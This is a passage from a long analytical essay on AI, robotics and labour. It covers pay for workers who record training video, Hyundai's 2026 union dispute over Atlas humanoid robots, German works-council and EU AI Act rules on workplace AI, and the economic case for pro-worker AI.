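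Mistakes about consent are particularly hard to correct. Khanna warns in *How to Design an Egocentric Data Collection Protocol for Robotics Programs*, guidance from a company that sells such data, that a firm can't apply consent retroactively without discarding footage. If a developer has already trained a model on a video, deleting the video does not remove what the model learned from it, so the developer would have to train the model again without it. An enforceable right to withdraw is therefore most useful in the first days, before the footage leaves the factory.

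Payment is easier to change, and data firms seem able to pay workers for the recordings. Kirubakaran earns $90 a month for six days a week of about nine hours, roughly 38 cents an hour. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes a housewife who earns just over two dollars for an hour of video of her chores. Scroll cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion over two to three years on 100 million to a billion hours of footage. That is $15 an hour using both low figures and $50 using both high ones. Some of this money must cover cameras, labelling and failed recordings, but a data firm could pay a worker several times her hourly wage for each hour of footage and still have most of the price left.

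Paying workers more would not settle who owns the recorded skill. A single payment might be fair for an hour of a worker's time but small compared with the value of a system that uses her movements for years. Higher pay would also not help colleagues who were never filmed but could lose their jobs to the same robot.

### Skill that can leave the factory

Record-playback also turned a worker's skill into a recording, but each tape was made for one part on one kind of machine and had little use elsewhere. A dataset of hand movements is useful for many tasks and costs almost nothing to copy. Build AI could publish its 100,000 hours without recording another worker.

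The dataset also leaves each worker with less bargaining power than a machinist had. Someone who wore a camera at Pearl Global from 10 am to 4 pm for six days would have supplied 36 hours, or 0.036 per cent of a collection that size. The developer would hardly notice if she refused, whereas there was no tape if a machinist refused to cut the first part. Some economists have proposed property rights in workers' expertise, but a right that each person could sell separately would probably fetch very little. Kapoor argues for collective data rights partly for this reason, since the recordings affect workers as a group. A union that could withhold a whole factory's footage would have more bargaining power, though data firms could still go to a factory without a union.

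The workers whose recordings train the robots may not be the first to work beside them. Ravi Shankar, the chief executive of Objectways, told NPR that he expects AI robots to cost more than human labour in India. He said his Indian clients want them for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees, or for gruelling ones, such as removing the stems from chillies. One household robot on sale costs $20,000, which is more than 18 years of Kirubakaran's pay, not counting electricity and repairs. A factory robot may cost more or less, but the comparison shows why a plant in Karur would be slow to buy one.

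In a country with much higher wages, the same robot could pay for itself quickly if it did the job well. A clothing brand could then move some of its orders there from India. Kirubakaran's factory might lose work to a robot trained partly on her movements, even if the factory never installed one. An agreement with her employer about robots on its premises would not prevent this.

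## Hyundai's dispute over humanoid robots

Unlike the garment workers near Delhi, workers at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, had a union that could stop production. The union has almost 40,000 members, and in 2026 it bargained over humanoid robots before any had arrived in a Korean plant. Hyundai Motor Group, which includes the carmaker, also controls Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the robots, so the union was closer to the robots' designers than most factory workers ever get.

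### The plan for Atlas

In January 2026, at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas, Hyundai showed the production version of Atlas, a roughly human-shaped robot. The group planned to have a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. It would start using Atlas that year at its car plant in the US state of Georgia, and aimed to extend the robots to all its production sites later. The group's statement, published by Boston Dynamics (2026), described robots that would assist people and do dangerous or repetitive tasks. That description excludes very little of the work in a car factory, because much of the assembly is repetitive.

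The union answered in an internal letter on 22 January. According to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), it told members that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without an agreement between the union and management. The union also complained that the Georgia plant was already taking production from Korea.

According to an estimate in The Korea Times (2026), maintaining a humanoid robot costs up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year, far less than a worker's pay. The figure excludes the robot's price. The comparison also depends on how much of a person's work one robot can do, which nobody had yet shown on a Hyundai line.

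### From the talks to the strikes

Annual wage talks opened on 6 May. At the eighth round, in June, the union said that the company must not use AI to replace workers. Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks* reports that the company replied that existing laws on AI and personal data gave enough protection and that it was too early to predict the effect on employment. By then the group already planned to put more than 25,000 robots into the plants of Hyundai and its sister company, Kia.

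On 12 June the union declared that the talks had broken down. In a vote on 24 June, 86.65 per cent of all members authorised a strike, and a day later a state commission suspended its mediation, which made a strike legal. Members stopped work for two hours a day from 13 to 15 July. The stoppages grew to four hours a shift and ended with a full eight-hour strike on 21 August, the first in ten years. By then each worker had struck for 60 hours, and the production lines had lost 120 hours because both daily shifts stopped.

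Estimates of the lost sales differ. Most reports repeat an industry figure of about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won, which works out at a plausible 42 million won (about $30,000) per vehicle. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, says only that lost sales exceeded 1 trillion won. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) gives 54,000 vehicles but only 20.128 billion won, or about $270 per vehicle, so the won figure is almost certainly a mistake. Lost sales overstate lost profit, and the company could make up some of the production later.

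### What the union asked for and what it got

The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August.

| Union demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise monthly base pay by 149,600 won, not counting seniority rises | 100,000 won (about $72), including seniority rises |
| Pay 30% of last year's net profit as a performance bonus | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Raise the regular bonus from 750% to 800% | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
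| Raise the retirement age from 60 to as much as 65 | Only if the law changes |
| Reinstate dismissed union members | Refused |
| Hire more workers | 500 production workers in 2027 and 2028 |
| Introduce a full monthly salary | Further discussion in the medium to long term |
| Guarantee jobs and working conditions in relation to AI | Shared information, a joint response and discussion |

The company also agreed to drop ten legal actions against the union, worth 21.17 billion won, according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026). The union valued the whole package at 40.84 million won per member.

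Members approved the deal on 31 August. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports that 19,183 of the 31,166 voters (61.55 per cent) were in favour. That is 48 per cent of the whole membership, compared with the 87 per cent who had authorised the strike. The vote was on the whole package, so it doesn't show what members thought of the robot terms. On 7 September, Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Wage Settlement* (2026) described Hyundai as the last of the country's five big carmakers to settle.

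The reported terms do not give the union a right of consent. The company said in a statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), that the two sides would "transparently share information on new projects" and respond jointly to changes in the industry. Reuters, which saw the agreement, reported in AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) that they agreed to discuss employment matters when the company rolls out new businesses. Nothing in these terms stops the company from going ahead after that discussion. The union also accepts in the deal that robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, are essential to the company's future.

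A July report in 이데일리 supports the same conclusion. According to its headline, *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026), the company would consult the union on AI under a new-technology accord that was then close to completion. The headline's verb, 협의한다, means "consult"; Korean uses a different verb for "agree". The union's January letter may have relied on an older collective agreement, which the reported terms neither strengthen nor cancel. But if the letter is read as a demand for a veto, the August deal did not grant one.

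The 500 new jobs are more definite, though they equal only 1.3 per cent of the union's membership. 이 (2026) reports in *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용···노사 잠정 합의* that the new hires will replace retiring workers and staff a new plant. The company can keep this promise and still shrink its total workforce if more than 500 people retire.

### Why robots threaten overtime first

Hyundai moved its production workers from hourly wages to monthly salaries in 2012, but it still pays overtime and night-shift allowances by the hour. Under a full monthly salary, it would include these allowances in fixed pay. On 8 July, five days before the first stoppage, the two sides agreed to study this change.

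An invented example shows why the union raised this together with robots. Suppose 100 workers each earn 4 million won a month for 160 hours, or 25,000 won an hour. Each also works 20 hours of overtime at one and a half times that rate, which adds 750,000 won. Together they work 18,000 hours a month. If robots take over 2,000 of those hours, a ninth of the total, the company can end overtime. Nobody loses a job, but everyone's pay falls by about 16 per cent. Managers have good reason to cut overtime first, because it costs the most per hour and they can cut it without dismissing anybody.

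A fixed salary would prevent this loss, but the company would then save nothing by using a robot to replace overtime, because it would have to pay the 750,000 won anyway. The robot would pay for itself only if the plant made more cars or employed fewer people. Fixed pay could therefore protect the earnings of workers who stay but give managers a stronger reason not to replace those who retire. The union's demand for new hiring partly addressed that problem.

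Employers had other objections. In *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026), the automotive professor Kim Pil-soo argues that car production rises and falls during the year and that fixed allowances would take away much of a company's flexibility. Others feared that workers would lose motivation or that smaller manufacturers would face the same demand. Hyundai said that agreeing to a study did not mean it had decided to adopt the system.

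### How far this was a strike about robots

The strike at Hyundai Motor had more causes than the plan to introduce Atlas humanoid robots. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, attributes the strike to that plan alone and calls it the first time a dispute over humanoid robots had halted a car plant. The article also dates the start of the strike to 15 July, two days after it actually began. The union had also struck in 2025, before the group announced the plan. 최 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 임협 잠정합의안 찬반투표 돌입…밤늦게 결과*, lists the disputed issues as pay and performance bonuses, dismissed members, retirement and the regular bonus, but not robots. Record bonuses at the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix had also raised workers' expectations.

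The order of events supports this reading. The two sides were close to a deal on new technology by 6 July and agreed on the salary study two days later. The union then struck for 60 hours, and money was in dispute throughout.

Lee, however, names new technology as one of the main obstacles to a deal. Robots also made some of the other demands more urgent, because a later retirement age or a promise to hire is worth more to workers who expect automation to shrink the workforce. The dispute is probably best described as a strike over pay and job security in which the robot plan gave workers more to lose. The 60 hours of lost work do not measure how strongly workers opposed Atlas.

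홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, reports that Kia reached a tentative deal on the same day as Hyundai, without a strike. The deal included a promise that the company and union would respond jointly to industrial change and try to turn competitiveness into secure jobs. Hyundai's workers may therefore have been able to get most of what they won on robots without striking. But Kia's managers had just seen the stoppages at Hyundai, so Kia's union may have benefited from them.

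### Management's case

Hyundai argued that it had to adopt robots to survive. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reports that sales rose by 3.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, but operating profit fell by 30.8 per cent after the United States imposed tariffs. Chinese carmakers were becoming stronger competitors in electric vehicles. If rivals automate and Hyundai does not, its Korean workers could still lose their jobs to robots at other companies.

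This is a serious argument for automating, and the union accepted much of it in August, but it is a weaker argument for refusing job guarantees. Competition may force a company to cut the cost of a car, but it doesn't determine whether the company does so by dismissing people, letting them retire or moving them to other work. It also doesn't determine which tasks the robots get or whether line workers learn to supervise and repair them. A guarantee would still leave the company with less money for new models in a slump, because it couldn't reduce its workforce.

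### Bargaining before installation

The design of Atlas was largely settled when the talks began, because the group had already shown a production version and announced a factory to build it. The union did not ask for a different machine, such as a lifting aid that a worker controls. Plans for installing Atlas were much less settled. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) reported in July that the company had made no decision about humanoid robots in its Korean plants.

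The union faced the dilemma that Collingridge described. It could still influence the installation, but it was hard to know what to ask for because nobody could say which jobs Atlas would do well or how many people it would need around it. A promise of information was a reasonable thing to win, because the union can make specific demands once it knows more. However, it will need some way to enforce them. It will bargain again in 2027, before the first planned use in Georgia, and the threat of another strike may then help it more than the wording of the 2026 deal.

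A less noticed agreement may matter more for the Korean plants. On 26 June, two days after the strike vote, the union and the company agreed on terms for rebuilding Plant 1 and Line 42 at Ulsan, Hyundai's main site. According to Herald Business, demolition will start in September 2027 and the work will take about 40 months. The new plant will switch production between several models and use more automation. The company must explain the layout and equipment installation to the union and follow collective bargaining procedures at each phase.

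Workers who move elsewhere during the rebuilding will have priority if they want to return, but only in line with the new plant's operating plan, so fewer can come back if the plan has fewer jobs. Some members objected that the agreement did not specify staffing levels or how the plant would run. One union official expected the agreement to set the standard for later rebuilds at Ulsan and warned that "getting the first step wrong" would mean repeating the same problems.

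The official had a point, because a building is harder to change than a robot's tasks. A humanoid robot can in principle work at a station designed for a person. If it performs poorly, managers can put a person back, as long as someone still knows the job. If the architects of the new plant leave no room for people at those stations, managers would have to rebuild part of the line to bring them back.

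### A union in Korea and a robot in Georgia

The union's warning about "not a single robot" applied to workplaces where it has members, so the union can't keep the first Atlas robots out of the Georgia plant, where they will handle parts. By the time the company proposes them for Ulsan, engineers will have improved the software, written procedures and set staffing levels around them, with little say from the Korean workers. Each improvement makes the robot more attractive to the next plant, as in Arthur's model.

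If robots make labour cheaper in Georgia, keeping them out of Ulsan would also give managers another reason to move work to Georgia. The group plans to raise the Georgia plant's annual capacity to 500,000 vehicles by 2028, and in June the company and the union were already discussing a transfer of export production to the United States. A veto over robots in Korea would therefore protect fewer jobs than it seems to unless the union could also influence where the company builds its cars.

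The union has some influence over that. It can bargain over which models Korean plants make and how much production moves abroad, and a strike in Korea hurts the company that profits from Georgia. It could also use Georgia as a test, since records of injuries, breakdowns, staffing and overtime there would show some of the harms before anyone installs a robot in Ulsan. The promise to share information on new projects could cover these records, if the company agrees to read it that way. With demolition in September 2027 and 40 months of work, the rebuilt plant would open around the start of 2031, up to three years after Atlas starts in Georgia. But managers will have to order much of the equipment well before then.

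## Consultation rights and workplace AI law in Europe

After its strike, Hyundai's union had a promise of information about new technology but no right to refuse it. German law gives workers' representatives a right to information and, for some technology, a form of the right to refuse. Employees can elect a works council, and on certain subjects the council has co-determination, a legal right to agree to or refuse a management decision. In return, the Works Constitution Act (available in English from the legal database juris) forbids industrial action between a works council and an employer, though unions can still strike over collective agreements.

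### What a German works council can decide

The Act gives the council co-determination when an employer wants to introduce or use equipment "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court reads this wording broadly and applies it to any device suitable for monitoring. An employer therefore can't avoid negotiations by saying that a camera is only there to find missing screws. This interpretation suits a technology with many possible uses, because a later manager might use the camera to rank workers even if the manager who installed it did not want to.

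If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair, or the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If they split evenly, they discuss the matter again and vote with the chair. The decision replaces an agreement, and a side that thinks the committee exceeded its powers has two weeks to challenge it in court. The council's refusal therefore prevents the employer from acting alone, but it isn't a permanent veto.

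Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021) describes a 2021 reform that strengthened councils' rights in digital projects. The Act now requires an employer to tell the council in good time about planned working procedures that use AI. The two must discuss the effects on employees early enough for objections to influence the plans. A council that has to assess AI no longer has to prove that it needs an expert, although it must still agree the details with the employer. Without an expert, council members who normally assemble gearboxes would have to rely on the vendor's account of what the software records.

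These rights protect workers better against surveillance than against deskilling. If a plant wants to introduce a screen that dictates each step of a repair, the council can refuse to let the screen record individual technicians' times. But it generally has only a right to be consulted on whether technicians should diagnose faults themselves. The Act gives the council a say over training when a change leaves employees without enough skill for their work, but software that deskills a job leaves them with more skill than the job requires. The council can also demand remedies for changes that impose a special burden and obviously contradict established findings of ergonomics. A job that has only become duller would rarely meet that condition.

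Almost every digital assistant records who did what and when, so the employer usually needs the council's agreement. In practice, the council can use this right to bargain over matters where its rights are weaker. It can ask for changes to the instructions in exchange for its agreement.

### What an agreement can fix

The metalworkers' union IG Metall states its main aim for digital assistance systems in the title of an interview, *We must rule out performance and behavioral monitoring*. How a firm rules out such monitoring depends on settings that an agreement can specify. In one case reported by the international employers' organisation IOE, a company filmed employees during the Covid-19 pandemic to check that they kept a safe distance, then sent the images abroad, where they were anonymised. A German labour court found that, despite the safety purpose, the company had violated the works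 council's co-determination rights and, by sending the data abroad, had also broken an existing agreement with the council.

In a hypothetical example, a council might negotiate these terms for cameras above twelve assembly stations. Alerts about missing screws go only to the operator. Engineers see each station's cycle times combined across all three shifts. The plant deletes video after seven days, except for clips of defective units, and may not use any of it for discipline or bonuses. The vendor may not use the footage to train other products, and any update that adds a new measurement stays switched off until the council agrees.

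The limit on storage greatly reduces how much video the plant can accumulate. Twelve cameras running day and night produce 288 hours of video a day. With weekly deletion, the plant never holds much more than 2,000 hours. If it kept everything for a year, it would have about 105,000 hours, slightly more than the collection of first-person video that Build AI published.

Such an agreement is also harder to abandon than a manager's promise. It applies directly to everyone in the workplace, and employees can't waive their rights under it without the council's consent. The employer can end it with three months' notice unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. But its terms on monitoring continue to apply until a new agreement or a conciliation decision replaces them, so a new plant manager could not decide alone to open the dashboard to supervisors.

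All of this requires a works council. If employees have not elected one, the employer must still tell them how planned technology will affect their jobs, but nobody can exercise the right of co-determination for them.

### The AI Act's rules for workplaces

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly as a product. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for others that it classifies as high-risk. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The ban prevents a plant from using a camera to identify assemblers who look bored, but not from timing their hand movements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function.

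The EU AI Act classes AI for managing workers as high-risk. This includes systems used to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor or evaluate people. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* explains that such systems are high-risk because they may appreciably affect workers' careers, livelihoods and rights.

Whether workplace software is high-risk depends on how it is used. *Employment*, a European Commission page of examples, describes a manufacturer's software that is exempt because it only compiles attendance records into a monthly dashboard and neither scores nor flags anyone. Software that assesses voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee is outside the high-risk class altogether. A system that ranks workers and gives the best shifts to the highest performers is high-risk. *EU Commission publishes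 draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) adds that a system can be high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision, if its output heavily influences that decision. The Commission expected to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

By these standards, a dashboard like Optifye's, which reports each worker's performance to a supervisor, would almost certainly be high-risk. A camera sold to find badly placed parts bins probably would not, even if its owner could later use the archive to rank people. The EU class depends largely on a system's intended use, whereas the German right depends on what the system could do, so the German test is better suited to products that owners can easily repurpose.

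The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of employers that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. They must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system, and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them, but they do not need anyone's agreement.

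These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, firms must now support employees' understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

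| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | In force since February 2025 |
| Support for employees' understanding of AI | In force, in its weaker form |
| Information, oversight and logs for high-risk AI that manages workers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI safety functions in machinery | Due by 2 August 2028, under separate machinery rules |
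| National duties to inform and consult workers | In force |

The last row matters because the AI Act leaves national consultation duties in place, as *Recital 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms. A German works council can already negotiate over software that the EU's high-risk rules will not cover for another year.

Some software may escape those rules for much longer. A vendor that sells the first copy of a system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For example, if a vendor launches an assembler-ranking product in November 2027, a factory could buy the same version in 2029 and the vendor would still be exempt. A major redesign, even one that gave workers more control, could bring the full requirements into force, so the exemption gives vendors a reason to keep an early design.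 This effect should fade as old software becomes obsolete, but that may happen slowly for simple tasks such as counting pieces, which don't require especially advanced monitoring software.

The law also barely regulates AI that checks parts. The amendment clarifies that quality-control software is not a safety component if its purpose is unrelated to safety. Unless an inspection system also evaluates the inspectors, it will usually fall outside the high-risk class, so the Act won't determine whether inspectors see a heatmap or only a verdict. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues more generally that a framework based on product safety fails to address the unequal power of employers and workers. Employers can fulfil their duty to inform workers after choosing the system, which supports this criticism.

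### Proposed EU rules on algorithmic management

An EU directive regulates algorithmic management for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive gives these workers the right to receive information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. It does not give these rights to an assembler with an ordinary employment contract.

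The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that would include a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano reported in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to approve the resulting proposal. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, ban intrusive surveillance, and keep employers responsible for software they buy from vendors. They also want unions to bargain over how systems are introduced and designed, because workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed.

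The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that includes employers and unions, adopted its own recommendations on AI at work in March. According to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union federations, feared that the political climate would weaken any new rules. The postponement of the high-risk duties suggests her fear is reasonable.

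### Does representation change how firms use technology?

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), by Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini, used a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. It found that workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software, although one might expect them to buy less automation. *Contested Transparency* (2023), by the same three researchers and Stefano Dughera, found a similar pattern for digital monitoring.

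These comparisons can't show on their own that representation caused the difference, because successful or well-managed firms may be more likely to have both. The monitoring study also used legal thresholds. Many countries grant rights to representation only above a certain number of employees, and firms just above and just below that number should otherwise be similar. This comparison also found more monitoring where representation was present. It is better evidence that representation was the cause, but it applies only to firms near the threshold, and other rules may start at the same size.

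Belloc and colleagues suggest that representatives create safeguards that make workers less hostile to monitoring, which would let the employer gain more from installing it. But the surveys mainly record whether a workplace has a technology, so a firm that times every worker counts as a user in the same way as one that records only station averages. The results are evidence against the claim that representation blocks technology, but they provide much less evidence on whether representation leads to better settings.

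An OECD experiment in three German firms addresses that question more directly. It found that consulting workers preserved productivity gains while improving job quality, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. Three firms are too few to establish how often this happens, and German workplaces already have unusually strong habits of consultation.

### What middle managers decide

Many choices about AI involve no formal negotiation. *Middle managers' agency in shaping socially disruptive technologies* (Curzi, Callari and Lohse, 2026) draws on 2024 interviews with 26 middle managers at European manufacturers about collaborative robots, which are designed to share a workspace with people. Most of the firms were testing the robots or had only recently begun to use them.

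The managers looked for suitable tasks, won over colleagues, arranged the first installations and considered what workers' knowledge would be needed. They usually fitted a robot into the existing process instead of redesigning the work around both robot and worker. Some put the robot behind a fence because their firms' safety rules dated from older industrial robots. A machine sold as a partner for workers could therefore end up separated from them, even though no vendor or legislator had chosen this.

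Financial rules also shaped the choices. One manager wanted robots to take over overhead drilling, which damages workers' shoulders and backs over decades. But the robots were no faster than people, and he found the benefit very difficult to quantify in a business case. An employer that counts only output will tend to reject such a robot and approve one that saves labour, even if the drilling robot would do more for the workers.

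Several managers said that operators should learn to understand and repair the robots. This could reverse the division of labour in the Dutch factories, where foremen handled faults, but it could also give operators more responsibility without more pay. Workers had begun to wonder whether the robot was supporting them or the other way round. Curzi and colleagues conclude that such training does not automatically benefit both sides.

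The study shows how much is left to people inside the firm, but it relies on their own accounts. The researchers did not interview the workers, and managers may claim more concern for workers than their decisions showed. A manager who told colleagues that robots would enhance jobs was also trying to get the project accepted.

### Delay and cost

Employers' main objection to co-determination is that it slows them down. Luther, a German law firm, complains that some works councils obstruct projects and exercise their rights only for the sake of it. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, says that 80 per cent of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. If that figure is right, the Federal Labour Court's test covers a great deal of harmless software, and German firms may have to negotiate over software that foreign competitors can install without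 negotiating.

The complaint about breadth is reasonable, and delay can also be expensive. Suppose a camera system would save a plant €10,000 a month for five years, after which it would be obsolete. Six months of negotiation would cost €60,000 of the possible €600,000, and the employer must also pay for any conciliation. To make up for the delay alone, the agreement would have to raise the monthly savings by 11 per cent over the remaining 54 months. That could happen if workers would otherwise have hidden scrap or switched off their cameras, but a plant with good labour relations might gain much less.

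One of Curzi and colleagues' interviewees described a case in the employers' favor. His firm tried out exoskeletons, wearable frames that support the body during heavy work. A volunteer took his off after colleagues laughed at him, and the firm could never bring the devices back because the union defended workers who refused them. The workers' embarrassment may have ended a trial that could have spared some of them an injury.

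Belloc and colleagues' findings make it unlikely that worker representation generally keeps firms from adopting technology, although they don't measure how long adoption takes. The law firms, which advise employers, give examples of obstruction but don't show how common it is. The Works Constitution Act lets employers and works councils set up a standing conciliation committee and appoint a permanent AI expert, so they need not start again with every purchase. A short standard agreement for low-risk software would address much of the complaint while preserving the right to negotiate over cameras.

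### Products designed elsewhere

A works council negotiates with the employer, while the vendor decides what the product can do. As at MetalWorks, the plant cannot use a setting that the vendor never built. The council can insist on deleting video, but if the software cannot combine shifts in a report, the employer must pay for a change, find another product or do without the report.

Florian Butollo argued in *Designing AI tools to benefit workers* (2020) that workers' representatives should negotiate over investment and the design of the interface. The interface can let a worker choose among several options or present a single instruction as if there were no alternative. He also warned that AI systems keep changing after installation. German co-determination can deal with some of these changes because it covers the use of monitoring devices as well as their introduction, but only if someone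 notices what an update has added.

Councils have more influence over vendors when they negotiate for more than one plant, because a vendor has more to lose if every site refuses a feature. In a case described by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, the Federal Labour Court ruled that a branch's works council was not responsible for a headset system used across the company. Company-level negotiators, however, are further from the people who use the equipment.

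The AI Act will impose requirements directly on vendors, but only from December 2027 and only for systems in its high-risk classes. Aloisi and De Stefano propose making employers responsible for vendors' software, which would give employers another reason to demand changes before signing a contract.

Neither approach gives workers much say over which kind of machine a firm develops. A German works council can suggest other working methods and investments, and the employer must discuss them and give reasons for rejecting them. If managers proposed a humanoid robot like Atlas, the council could negotiate binding limits on what the robot's cameras record about employees. It could also suggest a lifting aid that a worker controls, but it could not make the company buy one.

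## The economic argument for steering AI towards workers

A works council can limit how a factory uses a machine, but usually only after developers have finished designing it. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call for governments to influence the design as well. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that AI could do this in many jobs but that the market produces too little AI of this kind.

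Between 1981 and 2016, workers' share of value added in US manufacturing (the value factories add to the materials and services they buy) fell from 74 to 46 per cent. Labour's share of national income fell much less, from 58 to 52 per cent. The three economists link both declines to automation.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds by their effect on the value of workers' expertise. Most of the examples below come from an electrician's work.

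| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | May rise or fall |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | An AI assistant lets junior aircraft mechanics do senior mechanics' repairs | Rises for juniors, may fall for seniors |
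| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need people to plan, install and maintain them | Rises |

A better cable stripper lets an electrician install more cable in an hour. If customers don't want much more cable, the price of installation may fall so far that she earns less. A robot that does the cable work makes her training in it nearly worthless in any job she takes next. Fibre-optic networks, by contrast, created work that nobody had done before, so the people who learned it didn't have to compete with experienced workers. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call only the creation of new tasks "unambiguously pro-worker".

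This reasoning depends on the scarcity of skills. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of training.

Three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics show how demanding the definition of "pro-worker" is. The first uses hard-hat cameras to direct untrained people through each repair. The second suggests tests to a trained mechanic and gives her simulated faults to practise on. The third teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Only the third is clearly pro-worker, because almost nobody does that job yet. Even so, the first spacecraft mechanics' advantage is temporary, since they will eventually compete with people who learned from a better version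 of the tool.

The categories are clearer for tasks than for machines. Acemoglu and colleagues list computer numerical control among the technologies that automated factory work, and numerically controlled machining among the new kinds of skilled work that appeared after the Second World War. Both descriptions are accurate. Which one applied to a machinist depended largely on who wrote the machine's programs.

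Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps. One gives custodial workers advice and checks that they have finished each task, while Amazon's Flex app monitors delivery drivers and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is much the same and call the difference one of "intention rather than technology". They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the custodial app the way Amazon uses Flex. A government could therefore fund a pro-worker tool that employers then use for surveillance.

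### Why the market might choose badly

An employer may gain from a machine that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a factory pays an operator $30 an hour, and her next best job would pay $20. A machine that does her work for $25 an hour saves the factory $5 an hour. But the machine costs $25 an hour and frees labour worth only $20 elsewhere, so the economy loses $5 an hour, and the operator loses $10. Economists call the extra $10 in her factory wage a rent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn such rents. Managers may also automate to weaken a union, as Noble suspected of the firms that bought numerically controlled machine tools.

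Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. They build what they expect employers to buy, and the leading AI companies have organised their skills and sales around automation software. Start-ups that build on these companies' products, or hope to be bought by one of them, tend to focus on automation too. This path dependence in business models can persist even if another kind of tool would be equally profitable.

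The last alleged cause is ideology. Many AI researchers regard artificial general intelligence, machines that exceed all human capabilities, as their field's highest goal. Acemoglu told Axios, in *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026), that a "replacing humans agenda" had taken hold among them. Johnson gave a less ideological explanation in an interview with MIT's Sloan School of Management. He called replacing people "the path of least resistance" because it requires little imagination from managers.

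These causes are plausible, but the three economists don't measure how much pro-worker AI is missing. They say that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotal evidence. The abstract of the version published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says that the market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment". The abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version says only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which is closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues have shown.

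Their case also relies on the technical claim that AI will work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. A tool that advises an expert can be useful despite its mistakes, but one that replaces her has to be almost flawless. This argument gets weaker as AI improves, because employers can then leave more of the work to it.

### How past research attracts new research

Earlier inventions can attract later researchers, much as earlier purchases attract later buyers in Arthur's model. The theory of directed technical change describes how profits steer research towards one kind of technology. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models researchers who choose between two fields, such as automation and tools that make workers more productive.

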